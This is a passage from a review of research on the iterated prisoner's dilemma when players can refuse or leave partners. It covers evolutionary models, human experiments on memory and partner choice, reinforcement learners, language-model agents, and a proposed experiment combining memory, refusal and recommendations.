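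In a population of 100, a mutation that stops agents from leaving defectors or retaliating against them has a 1 percent chance of spreading to everyone if it doesn't affect payoffs. Once it has spread, constant defectors can invade. Chance alone can remove the threat of punishment here, whereas in Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model, selection removed the memory that agents needed to refuse defectors.

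Graser and colleagues proved that, with or without the option to leave, no strategy or finite mix of strategies can resist every sequence of this kind. This is consistent with the condition δ(*b* − 1) ≥ 1, which ensures only that no single mutant can earn more than the rest of the population. In the simulations, populations went back and forth between cooperation and universal defection. Even under the most favourable conditions tested, the average cooperation rate was below 79 percent.

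Leaving can slow the breakdown of cooperation. If mutations are very rare, harmless mutants that can't punish either die out or take over before any defector appears, so it makes no difference whether the original agents punished by leaving or by retaliating. But if defectors appear while these mutants are still a minority, the defectors exploit them and reduce their numbers. If the other agents leave defectors rather than retaliating, the minority shrinks faster and defectors are less likely to take over.

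Graser and colleagues tested this in a population of 40 with four strategies. As mutations became more frequent, the time everyone spent using the strategy that leaves increased relative to the time everyone spent using the one that retaliates. This trend stopped only when mutations were so frequent that selection had little effect.

### What if agents make mistakes?

Agents in Graser and colleagues' model never defect by accident. If they did, some good partnerships would break up, but agents would lose far more points by staying together and retaliating permanently. With *b* = 3 and δ = 0.95, if one of two cooperators defects by mistake and both then defect for the rest of the partnership, each loses 2 points per round for an average of 19 rounds, or 38 points. If they instead part and find new cooperative partners, each loses only about 2 points, because the new partnership also opens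 with defection.

This calculation assumes that most strangers are cooperators. Agents could lose even less by forgiving the mistake, so the calculation doesn't show that leaving is the best response.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd (2025), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave*, simulated agents that sometimes made mistakes and could use any of 162 strategies. Each strategy specifies a first move and whether to cooperate, defect or leave after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When partnerships rarely ended for outside reasons, cooperation was much more common and more robust if agents could leave than if they could not. At moderate rates of error and experimentation, strategies that never leave, such as tit-for-tat, almost disappeared.

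Partners may also have to start over by accident, even though neither has defected. In Russell and colleagues' model, these accidental restarts have the same effect as a lower δ, because agents have less time to benefit from cooperation after the opening defections. With the usual payoffs, and if interactions would otherwise be very long, two opening defections can support cooperation as long as fewer than about 38 percent of rounds end in an accidental restart. More opening defections raise this limit towards 50 percent, but agents then spend more of each partnership defecting.

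### What if finding a new partner takes time?

The proof that agents can't all cooperate from the first round assumes that an exploiter finds its next victim immediately. If each search takes one round in which the agent earns nothing, the exploiter earns *b* every other round, or *b*/2 on average. A cooperator searches only when outside causes end its partnership, and it earns an average of (*b* − 1)/(2 − δ). The cooperator therefore earns at least as much as the exploiter if δ*b* is at least 2.

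With *b* = 3, everyone can therefore cooperate from the first round if δ is at least 2/3. The wait replaces an opening defection. At δ = 0.8, cooperators earn 1.67 per round, slightly more than the 1.60 they would with one opening defection and no wait. Economists had already studied this effect in labour markets, where the prospect of unemployment can discourage workers from shirking.

Search costs can keep cooperators with partners who defect. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to leave makes cooperation more likely if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. If it is very low, a victim may do better to stay with a defector than to leave. If it is high, a defector loses little when its partner leaves.

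Moderate delays may not prevent partial cooperation. When Izquierdo and colleagues added a delay or a payoff for being alone to their 2014 model, agents could still sustain partial cooperation by leaving defectors, as long as agents lived long enough.

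## What do people do when they can refuse or leave?

In experiments, people refuse mainly to avoid partners who have defected, and they cooperate more in the games they still play. But if one refusal cancels a game, they miss out on partnerships that could have become cooperative. People remember their partners' moves much less reliably than most strategies require, though a poor memory doesn't always make them less cooperative.

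### How many partners can people keep track of?

In *Working-Memory Constrains Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play the game either continuously or with a card-matching memory task between rounds. Students who played continuously seemed to take the last two rounds into account, while those who did the memory task tended to use a simpler strategy similar to tit-for-tat.

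Keeping track of many partners is another problem. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) had 216 participants in Berlin view photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, who cooperated or defected at random. Whenever a partner reappeared, participants earned 5 cents if they correctly recalled that partner's last move.

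The last two columns of the table are a calculation, not results from the paper. It is based on the assumption that participants always answered correctly when they remembered a move and guessed when they didn't, getting half of those guesses right.

| Partners | Wrong answers | Share of moves remembered | Partners remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 81% | 4 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 55% | 5 or 6 |
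| 15 | 24.0% | 52% | 8 |

In Çetin and Bingol's model, when cooperators and defectors are equally common, cooperators need to recognise about half of the defectors to do as well as them. People with 15 partners would be close to that threshold. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the simulated partners had no lasting habits to learn, and a partner who defects every time should be easier to remember.

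Many participants memorised only the cooperators or only the defectors and inferred the rest. An agent that accepts strangers needs to remember only defectors, but Volstorf and colleagues found that people tend to remember whichever type is rarer. This habit protects them best when defectors are a minority.

Stevens and colleagues also simulated nine strategies, none of which could refuse to play, and made the agents misremember some of their partners' moves. Cooperation collapsed when the agents made errors as often as the participants had. Two strategies that did well were constant defection and cooperating until the partner first defects, then defecting permanently. However, people may act less confidently on false memories than on true ones, whereas the simulated agents treated both the same way.

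### Does a longer record help?

Researchers can control what people know about a partner by hiding identities and showing only part of the record. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, with 368 students in groups of eight. The students played 150 rounds with randomly drawn, anonymous partners, so each pair met about 21 times. Before each choice, they saw both players' choices from their last zero to four games together. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

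Cooperation started at about 50 percent in every version. With no record, it fell to about 10 percent. With a record of at least one game, it eventually rose above 50 percent. It was highest, at about 60 percent, when students saw two games, which was significantly higher than with no record or a record of four games. The evidence that two games led to more cooperation than one or three is weaker.

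Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Students who could see a longer run of unbroken cooperation were less likely to defect. But a past defection influenced them more than past cooperation did, and a longer record kept each defection visible for longer. Students who saw only one game were also more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection.

This supports the idea in Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel's model that some forgetting can help cooperation, although the best memory length in that model was longer. The students couldn't refuse a game. If they could have, a long record might have been more useful for avoiding defectors, or it might have led them to refuse partners over old mistakes.

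### Does the option to refuse raise cooperation?

An exit option could reduce cooperation because it makes relationships easier to end. Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the doors of the prisoner's dilemma*, note that conventional game theory predicts more cooperation in ongoing relationships than between occasional partners.

Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared three versions of the game, each with 21 students in Barcelona. Each student played the other six members of a group of seven at the same time and chose separately for each. They played ten series of ten rounds and received new player numbers for each series. Students could look up all past moves, so they didn't need to remember them.

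The payoffs were 7, 5, −1 and −6, and both players got 0 if they didn't play. In the compulsory version, everyone had to play. With mutual choice, a game took place only if both players wanted it, as in most models of refusal. With unilateral choice, it took place if either player wanted it. The first three columns of results show shares of all possible choices.

| Version | Cooperation | Defection | No game | Cooperation in games played |
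|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 36% | 64% | – | 36% |
| Unilateral choice | 38% | 26% | 36% | 58% |
| Mutual choice | 25% | 20% | 54% | 51% |

Both kinds of choice cut defection by more than half. But mutual choice seems to have reduced the total amount of cooperation, because more than half of the possible games never took place. Hauk and Nagel suggest that with mutual choice, a player who wants to cooperate cannot show it once the partner refuses. With unilateral choice, that player can insist on another game. In the models, too, refusal prevents players from showing that they want to cooperate.

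It is unclear whether mutual choice left players better off. Two cooperators earn 5 points each, two defectors lose 1 each, and a defector and the cooperator it exploits average 0.5. If partners had always made the same move as each other, players would have averaged 1.64 points per possible game with unilateral choice, 1.16 with compulsory play and 1.05 with mutual choice. Exploitation lowers all three figures. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, players earned more with mutual choice than with compulsory play only if the share of possible games with exploitation was at least 7 percentage points lower.

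The experiment had only three sessions of each version, so some differences could be due to chance. The drop in defection is statistically significant, but the drop in total cooperation from compulsory play to mutual choice is not (p = 0.11).

It is also uncertain whether mutual choice makes people more cooperative in the games they play. *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk, 1999), the source of the data on mutual choice, reports a highly significant increase in cooperation (p = 0.003) from pooled data. When Hauk and Nagel treated each session as a single observation and added an earlier experiment to the group that had to play, the p-value was 0.20. The second test is safer because players in the same session influence each other.

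Players became better at excluding defectors as they gained experience. In the mutual-choice version, defections fell from 355 in the first series to 250 in the second. But from the fourth series on, a smaller share of all possible partnerships became cooperative than under compulsory play. Only one of the 21 students stopped playing altogether.

### Who refuses, and whom do they refuse?

Under unilateral choice, players who had chosen not to play but had to play anyway defected 81 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for players who had chosen to play. This fits Orbell and Dawes's argument that people who intend to cooperate are more willing to play.

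According to Hauk and Nagel, earlier tests of this idea were indirect. Orbell and Dawes used a separate group that had to play to estimate what people who refused would have done. An earlier experiment asked people to choose a move before deciding whether to play, but those who then refused had no incentive to choose honestly. Unilateral choice avoids both problems. But the players knew their partners' past moves, so many of those 81 percent may have been cooperators retaliating against a known defector. A one-off game with unilateral choice would better test whether defectors are generally more reluctant to play.

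The one-off setting may also explain why optional play raised total earnings in Orbell and Dawes's experiments, while the benefit of mutual choice is unclear in Hauk and Nagel's. Two people who will never meet again lose at most one good game when one of them refuses, but a refusal in a repeated game can prevent a series of good games.

Being able to refuse a partner may not help cooperators if people have to guess what the partner intends. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment in which people rejected partners more often when those partners intended to cooperate than when they intended to defect. The researchers had expected people to do no better than chance, but not to make more mistakes about cooperators. Players in Hauk and Nagel's experiment could see what their partners had done, which makes manipulation harder.

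### Do people give second chances?

With unilateral choice, the likelihood that a player tried to avoid the next game depended on what had just happened:

| Last game | Share of players who tried to avoid the next one |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2% |
| The player cooperated and the partner defected | 48% |
| The player defected and the partner cooperated | 49% |
| Both defected | 68% |

About half of exploited cooperators were therefore willing to play the same partner again. People seem closer to the patient agents in Görkem and Bingol's model than to the agents in Cinar and Bingol's. However, some of those exploited may have wanted another round only to defect in return. Players also knew their partner could make them play anyway, so refusing may have seemed less useful.

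The pattern also fits Graser and colleagues' prediction that cooperative pairs stay together while other pairs break up. But Hauk and Nagel's players already played everyone in their group, so refusing one partner didn't give them a new one. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a defector can move on to strangers.

### Does it matter what refusing pays?

In Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model, larger memories evolve only if refusing earns a higher payoff than mutual defection. Hauk tested a version of mutual choice in which refusing earned less than mutual defection, because mutual defection earned 1 instead of −1 while refusing still earned 0.

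People cooperated much less in this version than in the compulsory version where mutual defection earned −1. But the payoff for mutual defection changed too, and no group had to play with the new payoffs, so this difference doesn't show that refusal was useless. Hauk calculated that when mutual defection earns −1, cooperating first is worth the risk if the partner responds with cooperation at least 21 percent of the time. When mutual defection earns 1, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

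People's dislike of losses may have made the difference larger. They may risk cooperating to avoid a certain loss when mutual defection loses money, but prefer to keep the safe gain when it earns a little. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) note in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that models usually depend only on the relative sizes of payoffs, but people react to negative framing. Adding the same amount to every payoff could therefore change people's behavior, even though it barely affects selection in Cetin and Bingol's model.

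Although refusing was now the worse option, 18 of the 21 students used it at some point. They often refused for a while after a first-round defection, but rarely for the rest of the series. Some also signalled that they wanted to cooperate by refusing to play in the first round and cooperating from the second. Seven students used and understood this signal. Giving up a possible point at the start makes it more believable that a player would also refuse later to punish a defection. In one session, all cooperation from the sixth series onwards began with this signal.

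### How do people treat new partners?

In theory, if agents can leave and immediately find new partners, at least some of them must open new partnerships by defecting. The students in Barcelona were careful in a different way, cooperating with some new partners and defecting against others. In the first round of each series, they had no information to distinguish their six partners, but in the compulsory version they still treated them differently in 43 percent of cases. They defected against all six in 38 percent of cases and cooperated with all six in 19 percent.

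Hauk found that students often began by cooperating with only a few partners and approached others once one of these partnerships had succeeded. At some point, 68 of 70 students treated partners with identical records differently. The 70 include some students from a session that a computer failure cut short.

This looks a little like the fixed cooperation probabilities in the models of refusal, but experienced students behaved this way mainly at the start and end of a series, while most agents in those models randomise throughout. Rossetti and Hilbe similarly conclude that models of repeated games are good at predicting when people cooperate, but have difficulty predicting which strategies they use if the number of rounds is uncertain.

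People opened more generously in an experiment with changing groups. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) had participants in Japan play 180 rounds each, with up to five partners whom they met one at a time. A newcomer joined in about 10 percent of rounds. After about 20 percent of rounds, either the participant or the current partner could end their link, and a partner who left never returned. Participants believed they were playing each other, but their partners were computer programs.

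The 83 participants in the analysis cooperated with newcomers 64.6 percent of the time, although the newcomers defected in 58.2 percent of these rounds. Zajkowski and colleagues excluded four people who defected in more than 95 percent of rounds. Including them would lower the cooperation rate by only about 3 percentage points.

This result doesn't contradict the theory, because participants had to wait for a chance to leave, and leaving didn't bring a new partner. Two defections in a row also halved the chance that a newcomer would join.

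### What happens when people can leave but may forget?

Participants cooperated more in larger groups. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because losing one partner matters less when there are many others. Zajkowski and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When a group is larger, more time passes before a participant meets the same partner again, so the participant is less sure of that partner's last move. According to their model, people then rely less on reciprocity and more on their general willingness to cooperate.

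This may be why memory errors are less harmful among people than in the simulations by Stevens and colleagues. Someone who knows a memory is unreliable can fall back on cooperation instead of punishing a partner for a defection that may never have happened. This helps only if people are inclined to cooperate, because a person who tends to defect would defect more when unsure.

Group size could also be partly a result of cooperation. The computer partners were more likely to leave participants who had recently defected, so cooperating helped participants keep larger groups.

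None of these experiments varies memory and the option to refuse or leave independently. Zajkowski and colleagues' participants had more to remember in larger groups, but all of them could end links. Hauk and Nagel varied whether students could refuse, but gave them all complete records of their own games. Ma and colleagues varied the record, but made everyone play. The models predict that refusal stops protecting cooperators when people have too little information about their partners, and combining the last two designs would test this.

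These three experiments also can't show whether shared records matter more than the ability to leave, because participants learned about each partner only from their own games with that partner. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues' experiment on gossip suggests that partner choice has an effect beyond that of shared information, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

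## Do learning algorithms and language models cooperate more when they can refuse?

Learning algorithms cooperate far more when they can choose or leave their partners than when a simulation pairs them at random. The effect on language models is less clear, because the experiments described here vary the information a model gets about its partner but don't let it refuse a game.

### What do algorithms learn when they can choose?

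In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, had each agent learn whom to play and whether to cooperate. Each round, every agent picked a partner after seeing everyone else's last move. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

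Agents earned nothing for picking a partner, so they could judge a choice only by the game that followed. Being picked was valuable because each extra game could add to an agent's score, and agents came to favor partners that had just cooperated. When pairing was random, cooperating brought no extra games, and agents learned to defect.

When agents could choose, cooperation developed in stages over thousands of training episodes:

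1. Agents learned to defect before they had learned to choose partners well.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. But cooperators now played more games, which made cooperation more rewarding.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to retaliate, and exploitation became less common.
4. Around episode 10,000, mutual cooperation became the most common outcome. After episode 15,000 it was stable, and most agents played tit-for-tat.

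As in image scoring, punishing a defector damaged an agent's own record, so others were less likely to pick it. At some stages, unconditional cooperators therefore earned more than the tit-for-tat players that kept defectors in check. Agents in this model couldn't refuse a defector instead of punishing it, because they had to play anyone who picked them. The same rule applies in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), where agents use reputations to choose partners for ten-round matches.

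In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents leave a partner, which is a weaker option than refusing to play. Twenty agents played 20 rounds per episode with the usual payoffs. Before each round, either partner could end the partnership, and the simulation then paired the available agents at random. After 100,000 episodes, nearly 80 percent of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the figure levelled off at about 85 percent, whereas defection took over when pairing was entirely random.

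Agents learned when to leave before they learned to cooperate. Many adopted Out-for-Tat, leaving partners that defected and staying with those that cooperated, while others learned never to leave. When Leung and Turrini forced every agent to use Out-for-Tat, cooperation spread faster but reached a similar final level.

According to the paper's algorithm, an agent sees its new partner's last move even if that move was against someone else, so defectors can't completely hide their past by changing partners. The results therefore don't show whether these learners would cooperate with complete strangers, as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model.

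### How much must learners know about each other?

Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, tested what happens when agents don't automatically see everyone's last move. Thirty agents chose partners, and each could remember the last move it knew of for all 29 others, so agents were limited by what they observed rather than by how many others they could remember.

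| What agents know about each other | Games with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Only moves in their own games | Below 20% |
| The same, but the agent picked also learns from the game whether to pick that partner | Above 40% |
| The same as the row above, plus moves seen as a random observer, with one observer per game | Above 90% |

With one observer per game, each agent saw two extra moves per round on average. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85 percent, but adding a second observer per game raised it back above 90 percent.

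When games had observers, agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode. Agents that relied on their own games picked an average of only 1.5, so they were slow to notice when other agents changed their behaviour. Unconditional cooperators attracted many exploiters and could not refuse them.

Like Leung and colleagues' learners, Ashlock and colleagues' agents relied on their own experience, but they could refuse offers, and cooperation usually evolved. Refusal might therefore help Leung and colleagues' learners cooperate, although the two models differ in many other ways.

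An observer is more reliable than an adviser because it sees the moves itself. Leung and colleagues leave third-party recommendations to future work, so their result doesn't show whether learners could cope with biased or false reports.

### Why does leaving defectors help?

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) explain mathematically when leaving a partner helps learners cooperate. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts towards whichever move has brought more reward. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. If agents always stay with their partner, or always switch, the population ends up defecting.

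Suppose instead that agents play two rounds and stay together only if both cooperate in the first:

1. Cooperating in both rounds costs 2*c*.
2. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated. Partners it keeps are more cooperative than average, while one that defects always gets a random replacement.
3. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the next partner's expected probability of cooperating. The increase equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population, so it is worth *b* times that variance.

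With two rounds, cooperation grows if *b* × variance is greater than 2*c*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* is its cost, and the variance is in how cooperative agents are. If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and leaving a partner achieves nothing, because any replacement is just as cooperative. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. The paper gives a looser bound of four times. The requirement is less strict if agents play more rounds.

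This also explains why cooperation stays below 100 percent in the basic model. As agents become more alike, choosing between them matters less, and the incentive to cooperate disappears.

Over two rounds, a rule that keeps agents together only after both defect works equally well. An agent that defects in the first round then keeps its partner if the partner also defected, while one that cooperates always gets a random new partner. As before, cooperating therefore leads to a more cooperative partner on average.

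### How many rounds should a language model see?

A language model can play the game without being trained on it. It reads a prompt with the rules and a record of past rounds, then writes its next move. The number of rounds in the record acts as its memory length, though the model may not use all of them.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) limits the history in the prompt to a window of the last ten rounds because of an early problem with Llama 2. Over 100 rounds against a constant defector, Llama 2 began defecting after about five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. Window size made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

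Fontana and colleagues then tested the three models against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, repeating each 100-round game 100 times. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost every time. Llama 2 rarely cooperated unless the opponent cooperated in more than about 60 percent of rounds. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even when the opponent usually defected.

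Defecting always scores higher against such opponents, because nothing the model does affects their later moves. The experiment therefore shows how models treat partners with different records, but not whether they can build cooperation with a partner that responds to their moves.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested four models over 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. Over the first 14 rounds, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 46 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 43 percent, compared with 9 percent for o4-mini and 4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

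After round 14, Monoli and colleagues altered or shortened the record. The models received no history in half of the runs, and the table averages over both halves.

| Change to the record | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Remove the opponent's defections | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Show only the last three rounds | 24.9% | 20.5% |
| Show only the last seven rounds | 25.5% | 18.4% |

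Cooperation fell about as much when Monoli and colleagues changed nothing as when they erased the history, although they conclude that erasing it makes cooperation collapse further. Much of the fall comes from the first round, when models that could see the history all cooperated because they hadn't yet met a defection. Without that round, their cooperation rate was about 10 percent before the change and 9 percent after it.

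A shorter window also removes little useful information here, since any three rounds against a constant defector contain three defections. But models did cooperate less when they had a history, 17 percent of the time over the first 14 rounds, compared with 34 percent without one.

### What can a ten-round window hide?

A short record can be more misleading when the opponent responds to the model's own moves. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its deliberations before choosing a move. It played 250 games of 30 rounds with the usual payoffs and saw only the ten most recent rounds. The prompt gave a 70 percent chance that the game would continue after each round.

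At points in the model's reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it gave to each possible type of opponent and to each move. The table shows the averages of these probabilities at the end of its reasoning, not counts of the moves it played.

| Opponent | Probability given to the correct type, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
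| Always cooperates | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The model got better at recognising unconditional cooperators and exploited them. It got worse at recognising tit-for-tat, increasingly mistaking it for constant defection. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection look identical. The model could tell them apart by cooperating once and seeing whether the opponent followed, but if it keeps defecting it gets no new evidence. An agent that refuses to play with a cooperator it has misjudged also gets no new evidence to correct its mistake.

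This mistake lowers a player's score. If the game has a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect 10 points from the start of a game by always cooperating, but about 7.3 by always defecting.

The short window is only one cause of these mistakes. In 95 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model identified the wrong strategy, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The experiment didn't test a longer window, so it can't show how many of these mistakes more history would prevent.

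### Do language models treat partners as the simple models assume?

A defector can't profit from a game that another agent refuses to play, whatever kind of agent that is. But refusal protects cooperators only if they refuse defectors and cooperate with everyone else, and language models may not reliably do either.

Some models don't seem to cooperate much more when they will meet a partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent when partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both cases. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Being able to keep a good partner may therefore do little to increase these models' cooperation.

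Results from simpler learners may not carry over to language models either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 language models with the 20 to 50 percent cooperation rates typical of human studies. Every model either cooperated much more than that or didn't cooperate at all. A simple reinforcement learner cooperated in 42 percent of rounds.

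Such results could mean that models follow fixed habits. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which used a game about avoiding a shared loss, no model stopped contributing even when its partners' behaviour made contributing useless. But in Monoli and colleagues' experiment, models that could see the history almost entirely stopped cooperating after a single defection. Models seem to respond more readily to a bad record than to the prospect of future cooperation.

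A good record may not help an agent much. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several ways of supporting cooperation, including reputation. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, and they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against agents that had just defected. If models treat strangers better than known cooperators, defectors gain by moving on to new partners, and an honest recommendation may not protect a cooperator from defection. Contracts worked better in the same tests, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for all agents to cooperate.

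Models may also recognise the game from their training text. The prompt in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment did not name the opponent's strategy, but in one game the model's reasoning included the possibility that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat. A model that refuses to play with a defector might be applying advice from its training text rather than learning from play.

Prompt wording is another problem. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models with ten payoff scales and prompts in five languages. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best, so a purely strategic player would ignore the scale. The languages are harder to compare because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward.

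*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing the same game with different personas, instructions and ways of presenting past moves. Such tests would be especially useful for studying limited memory, because shortening the record of past moves also changes the prompt's length and appearance.

### What experiment would test refusal directly?

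None of the experiments above combines limited memory, refusal and recommendations. Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but all agents could read a permanent public log of messages. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) describes language models as underexplored in networks whose links can change.

A direct test could use 20 agents, ten run by a language model and ten programmed always to defect. The simulation would offer games to random pairs, as in Cinar and Bingol's model. Separate runs would vary three things independently:

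- **Memory:** each language-model agent can keep records of 2, 5, 10 or all 19 others, and must choose which to delete when its memory is full.
- **Refusal:** either agent can cancel a game, or both have to play.
- **Recommendations:** agents can or can't ask those they remember about a stranger.

The memory limit would have to cover everything the model can read, including its own notes, because it could keep a judgement there after losing the evidence for it. In half of the runs in Monoli and colleagues' experiment, models wrote reflections that stayed in the prompt after the record of moves changed.

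With the usual payoffs, a model that simply maximises its score would never refuse. Hauk and Nagel's payoffs, which make mutual defection worse than not playing, would give it a reason to refuse and allow some comparison with the students in their experiment.

The results should give cooperation both as a share of all games offered and as a share of games played, as Hauk and Nagel's do. Comparing the payoffs of the language-model agents with those of the programmed defectors would show whether refusal protects cooperators. A further version could test whether cooperation spreads by replacing the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones after each run.
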